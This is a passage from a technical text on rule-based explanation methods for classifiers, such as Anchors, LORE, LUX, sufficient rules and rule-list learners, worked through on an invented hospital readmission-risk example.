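| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% |

With anchors, the students answered fewer questions but were usually right, and they needed 10 to 19 seconds per prediction instead of 24 to 38. LIME did about as well on correctness in two of the four comparisons, so the advantage was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors. The samples were small and the students knew what a model was, so the figures are mainly of historical interest for anyone designing a display for a ward.

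### LORE: a tree fitted to both sides of the decision

Anchors explains why the classifier rates P1 as high risk, but not what would change that rating to low. LORE, a method by Guidotti and colleagues, explains both with one small decision tree. It uses a genetic algorithm to generate records similar to P1, some rated high risk and some low, and fits the tree to them.

The default is 1,000 neighbours, half of them with P1's class and half with the other. Each half begins as identical copies of P1's record. In each of ten generations, the algorithm selects the records with the highest scores, swaps values between some pairs, and replaces some values with random ones from the same variable's distribution. The score of a record z is

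[1 if z has the wanted class] + [1 − distance between z and x] − [1 if z is identical to x].

Suppose the algorithm changes P1's admission to "elective". The output stays "high" because P1 has diabetes. Two of the four variables are categories and one of those two has changed, so the distance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 and the score in the "high" half is 1.75. An unchanged copy scores only 1. If the algorithm also changes diabetes to "no", the output becomes "low", the distance is 0.5, and the record scores 1.5 in the "low" half. Records just across the boundary therefore score highest in the "low" half, and the tree gets most of its data from near where the output changes.

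LORE then fits a decision tree to all the neighbours, using the classifier's outputs as labels. For P1, the tree might first split on whether creatinine is at least 1.5. If it isn't, the prediction is "low". If it is, the next split is on admission, where "emergency" leads to "high" and "elective" leads to a final split on diabetes. P1's path gives the rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency, so high". The variables don't need to be discretised beforehand because the cuts are set when the tree is fitted.

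The two paths that end in "low" give the counterfactual rules "creatinine below 1.5" and "creatinine at least 1.5, elective and no diabetes". P1 fails one condition of the first and two of the second. LORE keeps only the rules with the fewest failed conditions, so the screen would show the first.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, re-offending and credit. The tree gave the explained record the same class as the classifier in 96.2% of cases, so nearly 4% of the rules explained a class that the classifier had not assigned. Fidelity was higher, at 0.993, but it was measured on the artificial neighbours used to fit the tree, which makes it a lenient test. The counterfactuals did much worse, as the classifier agreed with the tree's class for only 58.8% of the records that LORE altered to follow a counterfactual rule.

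Because breeding is random, two runs can also produce different neighbours and hence different rules. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same records ten times and compared the variables in the rules using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of shared variables divided by the number that appear in either rule. LORE was more consistent than Anchors, but its variables still changed between runs. For neural networks, LORE averaged 0.69 to 0.83 across the three datasets and Anchors 0.53 to 0.79. For support vector machines, another type of classifier, LORE averaged 0.71 to 0.87 and Anchors 0.32 to 0.70.

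A later version, LORE_sa, uses a genetic algorithm to generate several neighbourhoods, fits a tree to each, and merges the trees into one before reading the rule. It merges them because averages vary less than single results. Users can also name variables that a counterfactual must not change, such as age, or may change in only one direction. The *LORE sa* software package offers a choice of genetic or random neighbours. Random generation is simpler, but in the 2018 experiments, a neighbourhood of nearby real records topped up with random ones had a fidelity of 0.904, compared with 0.993 for the genetic one.

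### LUX: real patients first

Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, object to building a tree mainly from invented records. They found that LORE and EXPLAN, a similar method, grew "phantom branches", their term for paths in the tree that no real case follows. The share of these branches rose with the number of variables. A doctor using a counterfactual rule from such a branch would be relying on a description that fits no real patient.

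LUX therefore starts with real records. For P1, it would pick the nearest patients of each class and add others around the boundary between the classes. If this selection overlaps a dense cluster of similar patients, LUX adds the whole cluster. It creates artificial records only to balance the classes or to fill regions where the classifier is unsure, and it moves their values towards the boundary in the direction given by SHAP's weights.

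LUX also builds its tree differently, multiplying each split's information gain by the variable's SHAP weight. An ordinary tree, which uses gain alone, would split on "age at least 65" rather than type of admission. But the classifier ignores age, and the common variant of SHAP that alters the classifier's inputs gives an ignored variable a weight of zero. The product for age is then zero, so LUX ranks type of admission higher.

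LUX can also split on two variables at once, using a sloping line instead of a limit on one variable. In one of Bobek and Nalepa's examples, the condition is x2 < 1.00 × x1 + 12.36. One such line can replace a series of single-variable conditions, but a clinician cannot check it at a glance, so LUX draws it on a scatterplot with the patient's position marked.

Bobek and Nalepa compared four methods on 57 real datasets. The published values appear to be average ranks, from 1 for the worst method to 4 for the best.

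| Measure | LUX | EXPLAN | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity (few variables) | 3.53 | 2.10 | 1.57 | 2.84 |
| Fidelity | 3.40 | 2.47 | 2.54 | 1.58 |
| Consistency | 3.51 | 1.96 | 2.84 | 1.68 |
| Stability | 3.31 | 1.31 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Coverage | 2.93 | 1.25 | 2.89 | 2.93 |

LUX's lead is statistically significant for simplicity, fidelity and consistency, but the paper does not mark it as significant for stability, and LUX only ties with Anchors in coverage. The ranks also don't show the size of the differences, and a method that returned no explanation for a case received the lowest score. The paper prints the same figures for consistency and for agreement with SHAP, which are different measures, so one row may be a copying error.

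In a small test, 12 people used LUX with its plots and 7 used it without them. The two groups did about equally well at predicting the classifier's output and at improving a counterfactual, and they rated the two versions almost the same (3.62 and 3.57 out of 5). Several people said that meaningful variable names and a realistic case would have helped more. LUX is also slow on large datasets, because every explanation needs SHAP weights, a neighbourhood and a clustering step.

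### Faster searches and conflicting rules

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on avoiding a new search for each patient. *ReasonX* (2026) takes its rules from a surrogate tree built before the patient arrives. On 100 test cases it was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors, and its rules had higher precision and coverage, though they were longer on average.

The comparison is imperfect because Anchors returned a rule for every case, while ReasonX returns none when its tree is not confident enough. Raising the required confidence lowered coverage for Anchors, as Qureshi and colleagues also found on healthcare data, but increased it for ReasonX, probably because difficult cases that would have had narrow rules no longer received one. For a clinician, having no rule may be better than having a poor one, but the patients left without a rule are often the ones who most need an explanation.

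When a hospital collects rules from many patients, some rules may also contradict each other. At a precision threshold of 80%, P5 could receive "creatinine at least 1.5, so high", and P8 could receive "elective and no diabetes, so low". Both rules apply to P8 but give opposite predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely and suggested warning the user and raising the threshold. At 95%, the rule for P5 would need a second condition, which would remove the conflict.

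Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, concluded that Anchors does not prevent rules for different classes from overlapping, even on real classifiers. They searched for overlaps with a logic solver, a program that checks whether any record could satisfy two rules at once. Their test counts every valid combination of values, including ones that no patient in the dataset has, so an overlap need not affect any actual patient. But if a patient does match both rules, the physician has two explanations, each presented as nearly certain, and at least one is wrong.

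### When the altered patients could not exist

The main objection to these methods is that they run the classifier on impossible patients. Suppose the table also contained the kidneys' estimated filtration rate, which falls as creatinine rises. If Anchors takes P10's row and changes creatinine from 0.9 to 1.7, the filtration rate in the row is still that of a healthy kidney, a combination no laboratory would report. The training data contained nothing like this row, so the classifier's output may be arbitrary, yet it counts towards the rule's precision as much as any other. Copying whole rows reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the new value comes from outside the row. LORE is more prone to it, since its random changes draw each variable's value without regard to the others.

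One reply is to use only real patients who satisfy the rule, but there may be too few of them. The rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" is right for four out of four patients, but a rule with a true precision of 50% would also be right for all four one time in 16. Finding 59 real patients who satisfy a rule with a coverage of 1.1% would take a dataset of about 5,400 patients.

Modelled records are a compromise. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025), a paper on frost prediction, groups the validation data into clusters of about ten cases and represents each cluster by its most central member. It then uses central members from nearby clusters to build at least 100 neighbours for a case, so that the neighbours stay close to combinations that occur in the data. It is unclear whether this works for patients with rare diseases, because they may have no nearby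 cluster. A third option is to state the known limits in advance, as Siala and colleagues do with logical constraints, and discard any record that violates them. Hatwell and colleagues avoid the issue by reading rules from the classifier's own boosted trees, which requires access to the classifier's internal structure.

Measuring precision on real patients can make a column seem to matter when the classifier ignores it. This classifier ignores age, but the older patients happen to have higher creatinine. It rates six of the nine patients aged 65 or over "high", so "age at least 65" has a precision of 67%, higher than that of "emergency". Altered rows avoid this problem. Overwriting the age in all twelve rows leaves precision at 50%, the same as with no condition, which shows that age has no effect. Altered rows can show which columns the classifier uses even if no real patient could have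 those values.

The objection is therefore stronger against using altered patients to measure how often a rule will hold on the ward than against using them to find the rule's conditions. It seems best to search with altered records, excluding impossible ones where the constraints are known, and then report the rule's precision on real patients and the number of those patients. For P1, the display would show "4 of 4 patients", which is more informative to the physician than "100%".

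### How a failed search shows on the screen

A very long rule usually means that the patient is close to the classifier's decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a classifier placed in the higher income group with a probability of only 57%. His anchor needed nine of the twelve variables, including his country, race, marital status and occupation, so it almost copied his record. A plain statement that small changes would alter the output would help a clinician more than a list of nine conditions.

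Long rules often have very low coverage, but short ones can too. In the same paper, the average coverage of anchors ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% across three datasets and three types of classifier. At 1.1%, a rule would apply to about 11 of 1,000 discharges. It may still be correct for the patient in question, but the physician is unlikely to use it again soon, and a display that omits coverage would not show this.

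The opposite result is a rule with no conditions and a coverage of 100%. According to the documentation of Alibi, a software package that implements Ribeiro and colleagues' method, this typically happens with very unbalanced data. If a classifier rates 97% of all patients "low", the empty rule already meets a 95% requirement for any low-risk patient. The search has worked as designed, but the rule doesn't explain why the classifier rated this particular patient "low".

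Sometimes no rule meets the requirement. The Alan Turing Institute lists this among the limitations of Anchors, along with arbitrary cut-offs and the computation that heavy sampling requires. Alibi cuts numerical variables at quantiles, and its rules only hold a patient's value to within an interval. With quartiles, P3's creatinine of 1.6 falls in the interval from just under 1.2 to 1.6, along with the values for P6, P11 and P12. Two of these four patients are below the classifier's threshold of 1.5, so even a rule with all four of P3's conditions would be right only about half the time. The failure is easy to miss because the software still returns the best rule that failed the test, so a hospital's display should check a rule's precision before showing it.

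Running the search only once doesn't reveal whether the rule changes between runs. *ABLE* (2025) makes it a basic requirement that a new random seed not significantly change a local explanation. P1 shows why the rule can change even without any error. One run may return "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" and the next "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes". The rules share one of three variables, a Jaccard coefficient of 0.33, which is about the average for Anchors in its worst case in Guidotti and colleagues' experiments. Both rules are true, because P1 has two sufficient reasons for the output "high". Fixing the seed would make the software return the same rule each time but would hide one of the reasons. Running the search several times and showing both rules would let the physician see that the output for P1 would still be "high" if the admission were planned.

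## Shortening a rule without making it false

The rule "age at least 65, creatinine at least 1.5, emergency and diabetes, so high" is correct for P1, because the classifier gives "high" to every patient who meets all four conditions. But it is longer than necessary. It covers only P1 and P3, and it wrongly suggests that the classifier uses age. Removing conditions solves both problems, but each removal can make the rule cover more patients, and the rule becomes false if the classifier rates any of them "low".

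How far a rule can shrink depends on which patients it has to be right about. Let f be the classifier, x the patient's record, and R(z) the statement that a record z meets the rule's conditions, which x itself must do. The rule is data-consistent if

f(z) = f(x) for every z in the dataset for which R(z) is true,

and sufficient if

f(z) = f(x) for every possible z for which R(z) is true.

The possible records are all combinations of values that the variables can take, whether or not any patient has them. A sufficient rule is data-consistent in every dataset, but a data-consistent rule may fail on possible records outside the dataset. The literature uses "globally consistent" for both kinds of rule. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use it for rules that no case in the dataset contradicts, while *Computing Rule-Based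 Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* uses it for rules that hold for every possible record.

### Deleting one condition at a time

The simplest way to shorten a rule is to remove one condition and look for a counter-example. If there is none, the condition stays out; otherwise, it goes back in. After one pass through the conditions, the rule is subset-minimal, meaning that removing any single condition would make it false. One pass is enough because removing conditions only lets in more patients, so a condition that was needed earlier is still needed later. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, say that most algorithms for finding one irreducible sufficient explanation rely on this property.

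For P1, suppose the test is sufficiency. Age can be dropped. Creatinine has to stay, because an emergency patient with diabetes and a creatinine of 1.0 would be "low". Either diabetes or emergency can also be dropped, but not both, so the result depends on which is tested first. It is "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes" if emergency is tested first, and "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" if diabetes is.

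Testing deletions against only the twelve patients can produce a third result. If creatinine is tested first, as it is in six of the 24 possible orders, the remaining rule is "age at least 65, emergency and diabetes", which covers P1 and P3, both "high". No further condition can be deleted, because the rule would then wrongly cover P9, who is 58, without the age condition, P11 without "emergency" and P7 without "diabetes". The rule is data-consistent and subset-minimal, yet it omits creatinine, on which every "high" depends, and includes the variable that the classifier does not use. A single 70-year-old emergency patient with diabetes and normal creatinine would refute it.

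### Three meanings of "minimal"

Authors use "minimal rule" in three senses, of which subset-minimal is the weakest. The second is having the fewest conditions of any valid rule. *Sufficient Reasons*, a documentation page for PyXAI, a software library that computes such rules, gives a small decision tree in which one case has two subset-minimal rules, one with two conditions and one with three. Deleting conditions could produce either rule. The third sense is having the greatest coverage for a given number of conditions.

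These meanings differ more when the thresholds can change. Among the patients with a "low" output, P8 has the highest creatinine, at 1.7, so "creatinine at least 1.8" has no counter-example in the table of twelve patients.

| Rule for "high" | Conditions | Patients covered | Data-consistent | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at least 65, creatinine at least 1.5, emergency, diabetes | 4 | 2 | yes | yes |
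| Age at least 65, emergency, diabetes | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| Creatinine at least 1.5, emergency | 2 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Creatinine at least 1.5, diabetes | 2 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Creatinine at least 1.8 | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| Creatinine at least 1.5 | 1 | 7 | no (P8) | no |

A search for the fewest conditions over past cases would choose "creatinine at least 1.8", which covers P1, P4 and P5. This rule is not sufficient, because the classifier rates an elective patient without diabetes and with a creatinine of 1.9 as "low". Such a patient is realistic, since P8 would become one if their kidneys got slightly worse. The classifier also doesn't use 1.8 as a threshold, and the search would choose that number only because of P8's blood test. A rule with a second condition is safer here and covers four patients instead of three, because it can use the classifier's real threshold of 1.5.

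### Searching past cases for the best rule

Rules of this kind can still be useful if the reader knows what they mean. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO published about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and asked researchers to explain predictions of default. In response, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) presented a model and rules that summarise its predictions in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. The rule for one applicant had two conditions, an external risk score below 63 and a revolving credit burden above 73. The model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the dataset who met both conditions.

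In Rudin and Shaposhnik's search, every case with the opposite prediction must fail at least one of the rule's conditions. For P1, the condition "creatinine at least 1.5" excludes five of the six low-risk patients, and either "emergency" or "diabetes" excludes the sixth, P8. Finding the fewest conditions that together exclude every opposite-prediction case is the minimum set cover problem. It is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly, but on the credit data a commercial solver typically needed less than 15 seconds per rule.

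Rudin and Shaposhnik prove that, for numerical variables, a search for the fewest conditions only needs to consider thresholds at the patient's own values, because moving a threshold closer to the patient can only exclude more cases. For P1 this gives "creatinine at least 1.9", which covers P1 and P4. A second step then relaxes the threshold one data value at a time, as long as the rule admits no opposite case. Lowering it to 1.8 adds P5, but lowering it to 1.7 would also admit P8, an opposite case, so the threshold stays at 1.8.

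On the credit data, rules with free thresholds had an average of 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 people, while rules over variables already cut into intervals had slightly under three conditions and covered 778. Rudin and Shaposhnik recommend avoiding such discretisation where possible. That is reasonable for describing past cases, but the next case may contradict a rule whose threshold stops just short of the nearest opposite case, as the threshold of 1.8 does.

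Some rules are also very narrow, which the averages don't show. Chen and colleagues measured how many rules covered fewer than ten people, first when choosing rules with the fewest conditions and then when choosing rules with the widest coverage at a given maximum length.

| Search | Average number of conditions | Rules covering fewer than 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest conditions | 2.9 | 9.7% |
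| Widest rule of the same length | 2.9 | 4.7% |
| One more condition allowed | 3.6 | 1.2% |
| Two more conditions allowed | 4.4 | 0.2% |

Choosing the widest of the shortest rules halves the number of narrow rules without adding a condition, and allowing one more condition removes most of the rest. A hospital that insisted on the shortest possible rule would give up a good deal of evidence to avoid one extra condition. Whether clinicians prefer the shorter rule is a separate question.

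Rudin and Shaposhnik call their results "summary-explanations" because such a rule can be true of every past case even if the classifier never uses the variables in it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, likewise say that the summaries show patterns in the predictions and do not aim to reproduce the model. "Age at least 65, emergency and diabetes" is such a summary. The method needs only the classifier's past outputs, so a hospital could apply it to a log of predictions without sending artificial patients to the vendor's software.

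### Allowing a few exceptions

Data-consistency is harder to achieve on a large dataset, which contains more potential counter-examples. In *Explaining with Greater Support*, Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) therefore require only that a rule's precision on the dataset, the share of covered cases that have the rule's class, be at least q. They call such a rule q-consistent, and an ordinary data-consistent rule has q = 1. For P1, "creatinine at least 1.5" qualifies with q = 0.85 but not with q = 0.9. It covers seven patients instead of three or four, and is right for six of them (85.7%).

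Peng and colleagues' introductory example doesn't show this gain. Its two rules have identical conditions, but the one without exceptions is listed as covering 594 people and the one with exceptions as covering 2,000. Identical conditions cover the same people, so the two counts can't both be right for the same data. The paper's experiments on the FICO data are more informative. The table gives averages over 40 runs, with at most four conditions per rule.

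| Search | People covered, 1,000 cases | Time | People covered, 10,000 cases | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no exceptions | 30 | 101 seconds | 22 | 31 minutes |
| Exact, q = 0.85 | 156 | 40 minutes | no result | over 2 hours |
| Sampled, with exceptions | 128 | 4 seconds | 962 | 4 seconds |

The first row shows how strict the data-consistency requirement is. With ten times as many cases, the share of people the rules covered fell from 3% to about 0.2%. Allowing exceptions increased the number covered fivefold at 1,000 cases, but the exact search became far too slow to use on a ward.

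The sampled search gives each condition a score, which is the number of same-class cases that meet it minus the number of opposite-class cases that do. For P1, the scores are 5 for creatinine, 3 for age, 2 for diabetes and 1 for emergency. The search then solves 40 small problems, each with 100 cases and a quarter of the conditions, and is more likely to pick conditions with high scores. This makes the search faster but the rules less accurate. At 10,000 cases, the rules were right for only 77% of the people they covered, well short of 85%. The scores can also favour the wrong variable, as they do here by ranking age above diabetes.

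A q-consistent rule is also harder to shorten by deletion. Removing a condition from a data-consistent rule can only create exceptions, whereas removing one from a q-consistent rule can raise or lower its precision. For example, "age at least 78 and emergency" covers P1, P3 and P7 and is right for two of them (67%). Lowering the age threshold to 65 raises precision to 80%. A condition that looks necessary may therefore become removable later, so a single pass of deletions doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal rule.

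### Proving that no exception exists

To show that a rule is sufficient, one must prove that it holds for every possible record. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, can do this. The formula encodes the classifier, the rule's conditions, and the requirement that the output be a different class from the one the rule gives. Any solution is a counter-example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule is sufficient. For the invented classifier, the rule "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" is sufficient because no values of age or diabetes make the output "low". For "emergency and diabetes", the solver would return a counter-example with creatinine below 1.5.

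How hard it is to shorten a rule without making it false depends on the type of model, and decision trees are the easiest. The usual explanation of a tree's prediction is the path that the patient follows, but this path can include conditions that don't affect the prediction. In the example tree from LORE, P5's path is "creatinine at least 1.5, elective and diabetes, so high". A clinician might conclude that elective admission raises the risk, but the tree would also have predicted "high" if P5's admission had been an emergency.

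*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a test for this. A condition is redundant if, without it, the patient's path still conflicts with every path to another class. In the example tree, the patient's path still conflicts with both "low" paths after "elective" is dropped, because one requires a creatinine below 1.5 and the other requires no diabetes. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) found such redundancy in trees from many published papers and textbooks, and even in trees that an algorithm had optimised to be small. In one tree that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev discuss, two of a path's five conditions are enough. They also report that for any number of variables, there are trees in which a path tests all of them when one would be enough. LORE's rules can contain redundant conditions in the same way.

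Rules from an ordered list are harder to shorten. Suppose the invented classifier took this form: if creatinine is below 1.5, low; otherwise, if emergency, high; otherwise, if diabetes, high; otherwise, low. The second line classifies P1 as high, but an emergency admission alone is not sufficient, because creatinine must also be at least 1.5. Computing a subset-minimal sufficient rule for such a list is NP-hard, although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev say that solvers do it efficiently in practice. The same method works for unordered rule sets only if the set gives every possible patient exactly one class, and they know of no learning method that guarantees this.

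Several rules can each be proven sufficient for the same prediction, so someone has to choose which to show. In an example from PyXAI's documentation, a 539-node decision tree that predicts re-arrest has 25 sufficient rules for one person's prediction. Two conditions appear in all 25, and the documentation calls these necessary. For P1, "creatinine at least 1.5" is necessary, "emergency" and "diabetes" each appear in one of the two rules, and age appears in neither. A display could put the necessary condition first and the alternatives after it. PyXAI also accepts weights for the variables, so clinicians could ask for the rule that uses the tests they trust most.

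One of the library's functions checks a rule without a proof, by testing it on random records (50 by default). If 5% of such records broke the rule, the check would find no violations about 8% of the time. A vendor that calls a rule "verified" should therefore say which kind of check it used.

### Building a rule from counterfactuals

Every counterfactual must break at least one condition in a sufficient rule, because the counterfactual receives another class. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* calls this relationship between rules and counterfactuals duality.

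LORE's tree gave two ways to turn P1's "high" into "low": lower the creatinine, or make the admission elective and remove diabetes. A rule that blocks both needs the creatinine condition and one of the other two, which gives the two sufficient rules that deletion found. P5 is already an elective patient, so changing creatinine or diabetes alone is enough. The rule must block both changes, so P5's only subset-minimal sufficient rule is "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes". Conversely, a complete list of subset-minimal sufficient rules is enough to work out all the smallest sets of variables whose change can alter the class.

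GreedyRuleCF, one of the paper's algorithms, uses this to build a rule from nothing. For P1 it could proceed as follows:

1. With no conditions fixed, it asks a counterfactual search for a record with another class. The search lowers creatinine to 1.4, so the algorithm adds a creatinine condition.
2. With that condition fixed, the search returns an elective patient without diabetes. Either "emergency" or "diabetes" would block this record, so the algorithm keeps two candidate rules.
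3. It takes one of the shortest candidates and searches again. If the search finds nothing, the algorithm returns that rule.

Each new condition therefore excludes a specific counter-example, so the method rarely adds a redundant one. However, the method always sets thresholds equal to the patient's own values. For P1 it would return "creatinine at least 1.9 and emergency", which covers two patients, although the same rule with a creatinine threshold of 1.5 covers four. Relaxing the threshold afterwards would fix this, but every step would need another search for counterfactuals.

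In the paper's test on artificial classifiers with known rules, GreedyRuleCF recovered the exact rule every time. When the known rule had six conditions, only 7.8% of the rules from Anchors and 1.3% of those from Rudin and Shaposhnik's set-cover method were free of counter-examples. On two real datasets with decision trees as classifiers, GreedyRuleCF always returned a sufficient rule with the fewest possible conditions. On one of these datasets, Adult, 87.0% of the rules from Anchors and 97.4% of the set-cover rules were not sufficient. The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage, because Anchors allows some exceptions by design and the set-cover method guarantees only data-consistency. Still, it shows that data-consistent rules are rarely sufficient.

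Neural networks were harder. The paper reports counter-examples to 1% of GreedyRuleCF's rules for the FICO data and 23% of those for a dataset of Yelp reviews, although its introduction says the algorithm only generates rules without counter-examples. This happened because GeCo, the program that searches for counterfactuals, sometimes misses one that exists, and the algorithm then stops and treats the rule as proven. The evaluation also used GeCo to check the rules, so the true failure rates could be higher.

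### Slow searches and impossible patients

The main practical objection to exact methods is that they scale badly. The Yelp data have 34 variables, so fixing ten leaves 24 free. If each free variable has only two values, there are almost 17 million possible records, and with ten values each there are 10²⁴. A solver avoids listing these records but needs the classifier's full internal structure, which a hospital that bought the software may not have.

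A hospital could do some of the work in advance by building up a stock of rules overnight, because, as Rudin and Shaposhnik point out, a rule found for one of 1,000 people who satisfy it can serve the other 999. Another option is to replace the classifier with a surrogate tree, for which proofs are quick, but a proof about the tree doesn't show what the classifier does for patients on whom the two disagree. A counterfactual search works directly with the classifier, but finding no counter-example is weaker than proving that none exists.

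Impossible patients would remain a problem even if computation were faster. They can distort an anchor's precision, but a single one can invalidate a sufficient rule. Suppose the classifier also required a kidney filtration rate below 60 before it returned "high". In older patients, a creatinine of 1.5 nearly always comes with such a rate. A sufficient rule would still have to list both conditions, because a record with high creatinine and perfect filtration is a possible input. The second condition would make the rule longer but exclude almost no real patients in this group.

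As with altered records, stated constraints can exclude such patients. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite work that does this for logic-based explanations, and GeCo also accepts constraints. If a constraint states that high creatinine implies low filtration, the extra condition becomes redundant and deletion removes it. But someone has to write the constraints, and a wrong one would hide real counter-examples. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* lists the dependencies between variables as an open problem.

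Checking only past patients avoids impossible ones but misses future patients, such as the elective one with a creatinine of 1.9. Statistical bounds can quantify this risk. For a clinical display, it seems best to search for counter-examples under a few doctor-approved constraints and restore a condition whenever the search finds a plausible patient. This test would rule out "creatinine at least 1.8" but allow "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency".

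## Choosing a small set of rules for the whole classifier

Rules found for one patient at a time do not together describe the whole classifier. The usual way to get a global explanation is to run all the records through the classifier, replace each patient's real outcome with the classifier's prediction, and train a rule learner on the relabelled records.

It is easy to skip the step of replacing the real readmissions with the classifier's predictions. A learner trained on the real readmissions of the twelve patients could find two rules, "creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency" and "age at least 70 and diabetes", which together pick out all six patients who returned to hospital and nobody else. But these rules explain the classifier poorly. They put P6 at low risk and P11 at high risk, so they agree with the classifier on only 10 of 12 patients, and they use age, which the classifier ignores.

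Training on the classifier's output also makes more examples available, because the classifier will label any record it receives. The learner can have far more examples than the hospital has patients, provided that somebody excludes impossible records.

### Four ways to build the set

Sequential covering finds one good rule for a class, sets aside the patients that rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, is the best-known learner of this kind. It begins with the rarer class and grows a rule on two thirds of the cases, adding the condition with the largest information gain at each step. It then deletes conditions from the end of the rule if this raises (p − n)/(p + n) on the remaining third, where p and n are the numbers of covered cases inside and outside the class. RIPPER assigns the most common class to patients whom no rule covers.

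Twelve patients are too few to split, but the growing step can be done by hand. With "high" as the target, creatinine gives the largest gain, and adding "emergency" then excludes P8, the only patient covered so far who is not "high". This rule covers P1 to P4. Of the remaining eight patients, only P5 and P6 are "high", and repeating the procedure gives a rule that covers them, "creatinine at least 1.5 and diabetes". With "otherwise low" as the default, the rules match the classifier on all twelve patients.

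A misleading result is just as likely. If the learner can choose its own age cutoff, "creatinine at least 1.5 and age at most 74" ties with the emergency rule, because P8 happens to be 77. Paired with the emergency rule, it also reaches 12/12, but clinicians would conclude from it that the classifier treats younger patients as higher risk. An extra record shows the mistake: for a 70-year-old elective patient without diabetes and with a creatinine of 1.7, this set predicts "high" and the classifier returns "low". Fidelity on the patients used to build the rules is therefore weak evidence, and the learner should be tested on new records.

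The choice of target class also affects which patients get a reason. If the learner describes "low" instead, two rules with three conditions in total are enough: "creatinine below 1.5" and "elective and no diabetes", with "otherwise high" as the default. This is one condition shorter, but every high-risk patient now falls under the default, so the rules give no reason for flagging the patients the physician worries about.

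An ordered rule list is a chain of "if" and "otherwise if" rules. The first rule that a patient meets decides the prediction, so rules cannot conflict, and a final "otherwise" covers the remaining patients. The list from the discussion of sufficient rules (below 1.5, low; otherwise emergency, high; otherwise diabetes, high; otherwise low) needs only three conditions to reach 12/12. It is less simple than that count suggests, because each rule after the first applies only when the patient meets none of the rules above it. A physician who remembers only "emergency, so high" will be wrong about P7, P9 and P12.

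An unordered set is easier to read because each rule can be understood without the others, but it is harder to apply because two rules for different classes can cover the same patient. For example, "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" and "elective and no diabetes, so low" both cover P8, so the designer has to decide which rule takes priority. Choosing the rule with the higher precision gives "low" (100% against 86%), which is right, while choosing the one with the higher coverage gives "high". A designer can avoid the problem by allowing rules for one class only, because overlapping rules then give the same answer, as they do for P1 and P3, who meet both two-condition rules.

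The remaining approach selects a few rules from a large pool, perhaps the local rules that Anchors or LORE found for hundreds of patients. This is a set cover problem again, but now the rules have to cover patients. The greedy solution takes the rule that covers the most "high" patients, then the rule that adds the most new ones, and so on. If the pool holds the two-condition rules along with "creatinine at least 1.8" and "age at least 65, emergency and diabetes", the two-condition rules cover all six "high" patients and the others add none. A classical result guarantees that a greedy choice of k rules covers at least 63% as many patients as the best k rules could. The selection depends heavily on the precision required for entry to the pool. If the requirement is 80%, "creatinine at least 1.5" qualifies, and the selection stops after that one rule because it covers all six patients.

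| Approach | If two rules disagree | If no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential covering, two classes | Cannot happen, since every rule gives the same class | Default class |
| Ordered list | The earlier rule decides | Final "otherwise" |
| Unordered set | A vote, or the rule with the best score | Default class or no explanation |
| Greedy selection from a pool | As for an unordered set | Patients left over at the end get the default or nothing |

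### How the measure decides which rule wins

The example has two reasonable answers. The single rule "creatinine at least 1.5, so high" has one condition and a fidelity of 11/12. The pair of two-condition rules has four conditions and a fidelity of 12/12. Whether matching the classifier on one more patient justifies three more conditions depends on how heavily the designer penalizes each condition. If the designer subtracts a fixed penalty per condition from fidelity, the pair scores higher only when the penalty is below 1/36, or about 2.8 percentage points.

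Many learners score rules one at a time, often by weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc):

WRAcc = coverage × (precision − share of the rule's class among all cases).

The short rule scores 7/12 × (6/7 − 1/2) = 0.208, and each of the longer rules scores 4/12 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.167. The short rule therefore ranks higher on this measure, despite its exception. Other common measures reverse the order, including lift (precision divided by the class's share of all cases).

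| Measure | Creatinine at least 1.5 | Creatinine at least 1.5 and emergency |
|---|---|---|
| WRAcc | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| Precision | 86% | 100% |
| Lift | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| RIPPER's pruning measure | 0.71 | 1.00 |

WRAcc favours broad rules. When half of the patients are "high", each covered "high" patient adds 1/24 to the score and each exception subtracts 1/24, so a rule that covers six "high" patients and one exception scores higher than a rule that covers four and no exceptions. Exceptions count for far less when the class is rare. If only 4% of patients are "high", one correctly covered patient makes up for 24 exceptions, so a learner that maximises WRAcc will return broad rules that are usually wrong. WRAcc also scores each rule separately. Taken as one group, the patients who meet either of the longer rules would score 0.25, more than the short rule, but a learner that ranks single rules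 never calculates this combined score.

Fidelity can be misleading on unbalanced data, where a default prediction with no rules can score 90%, just as an empty anchor can pass its precision test. Reporting agreement separately for patients rated "high" and "low" is safer.

### Guiding the search with SHAP values

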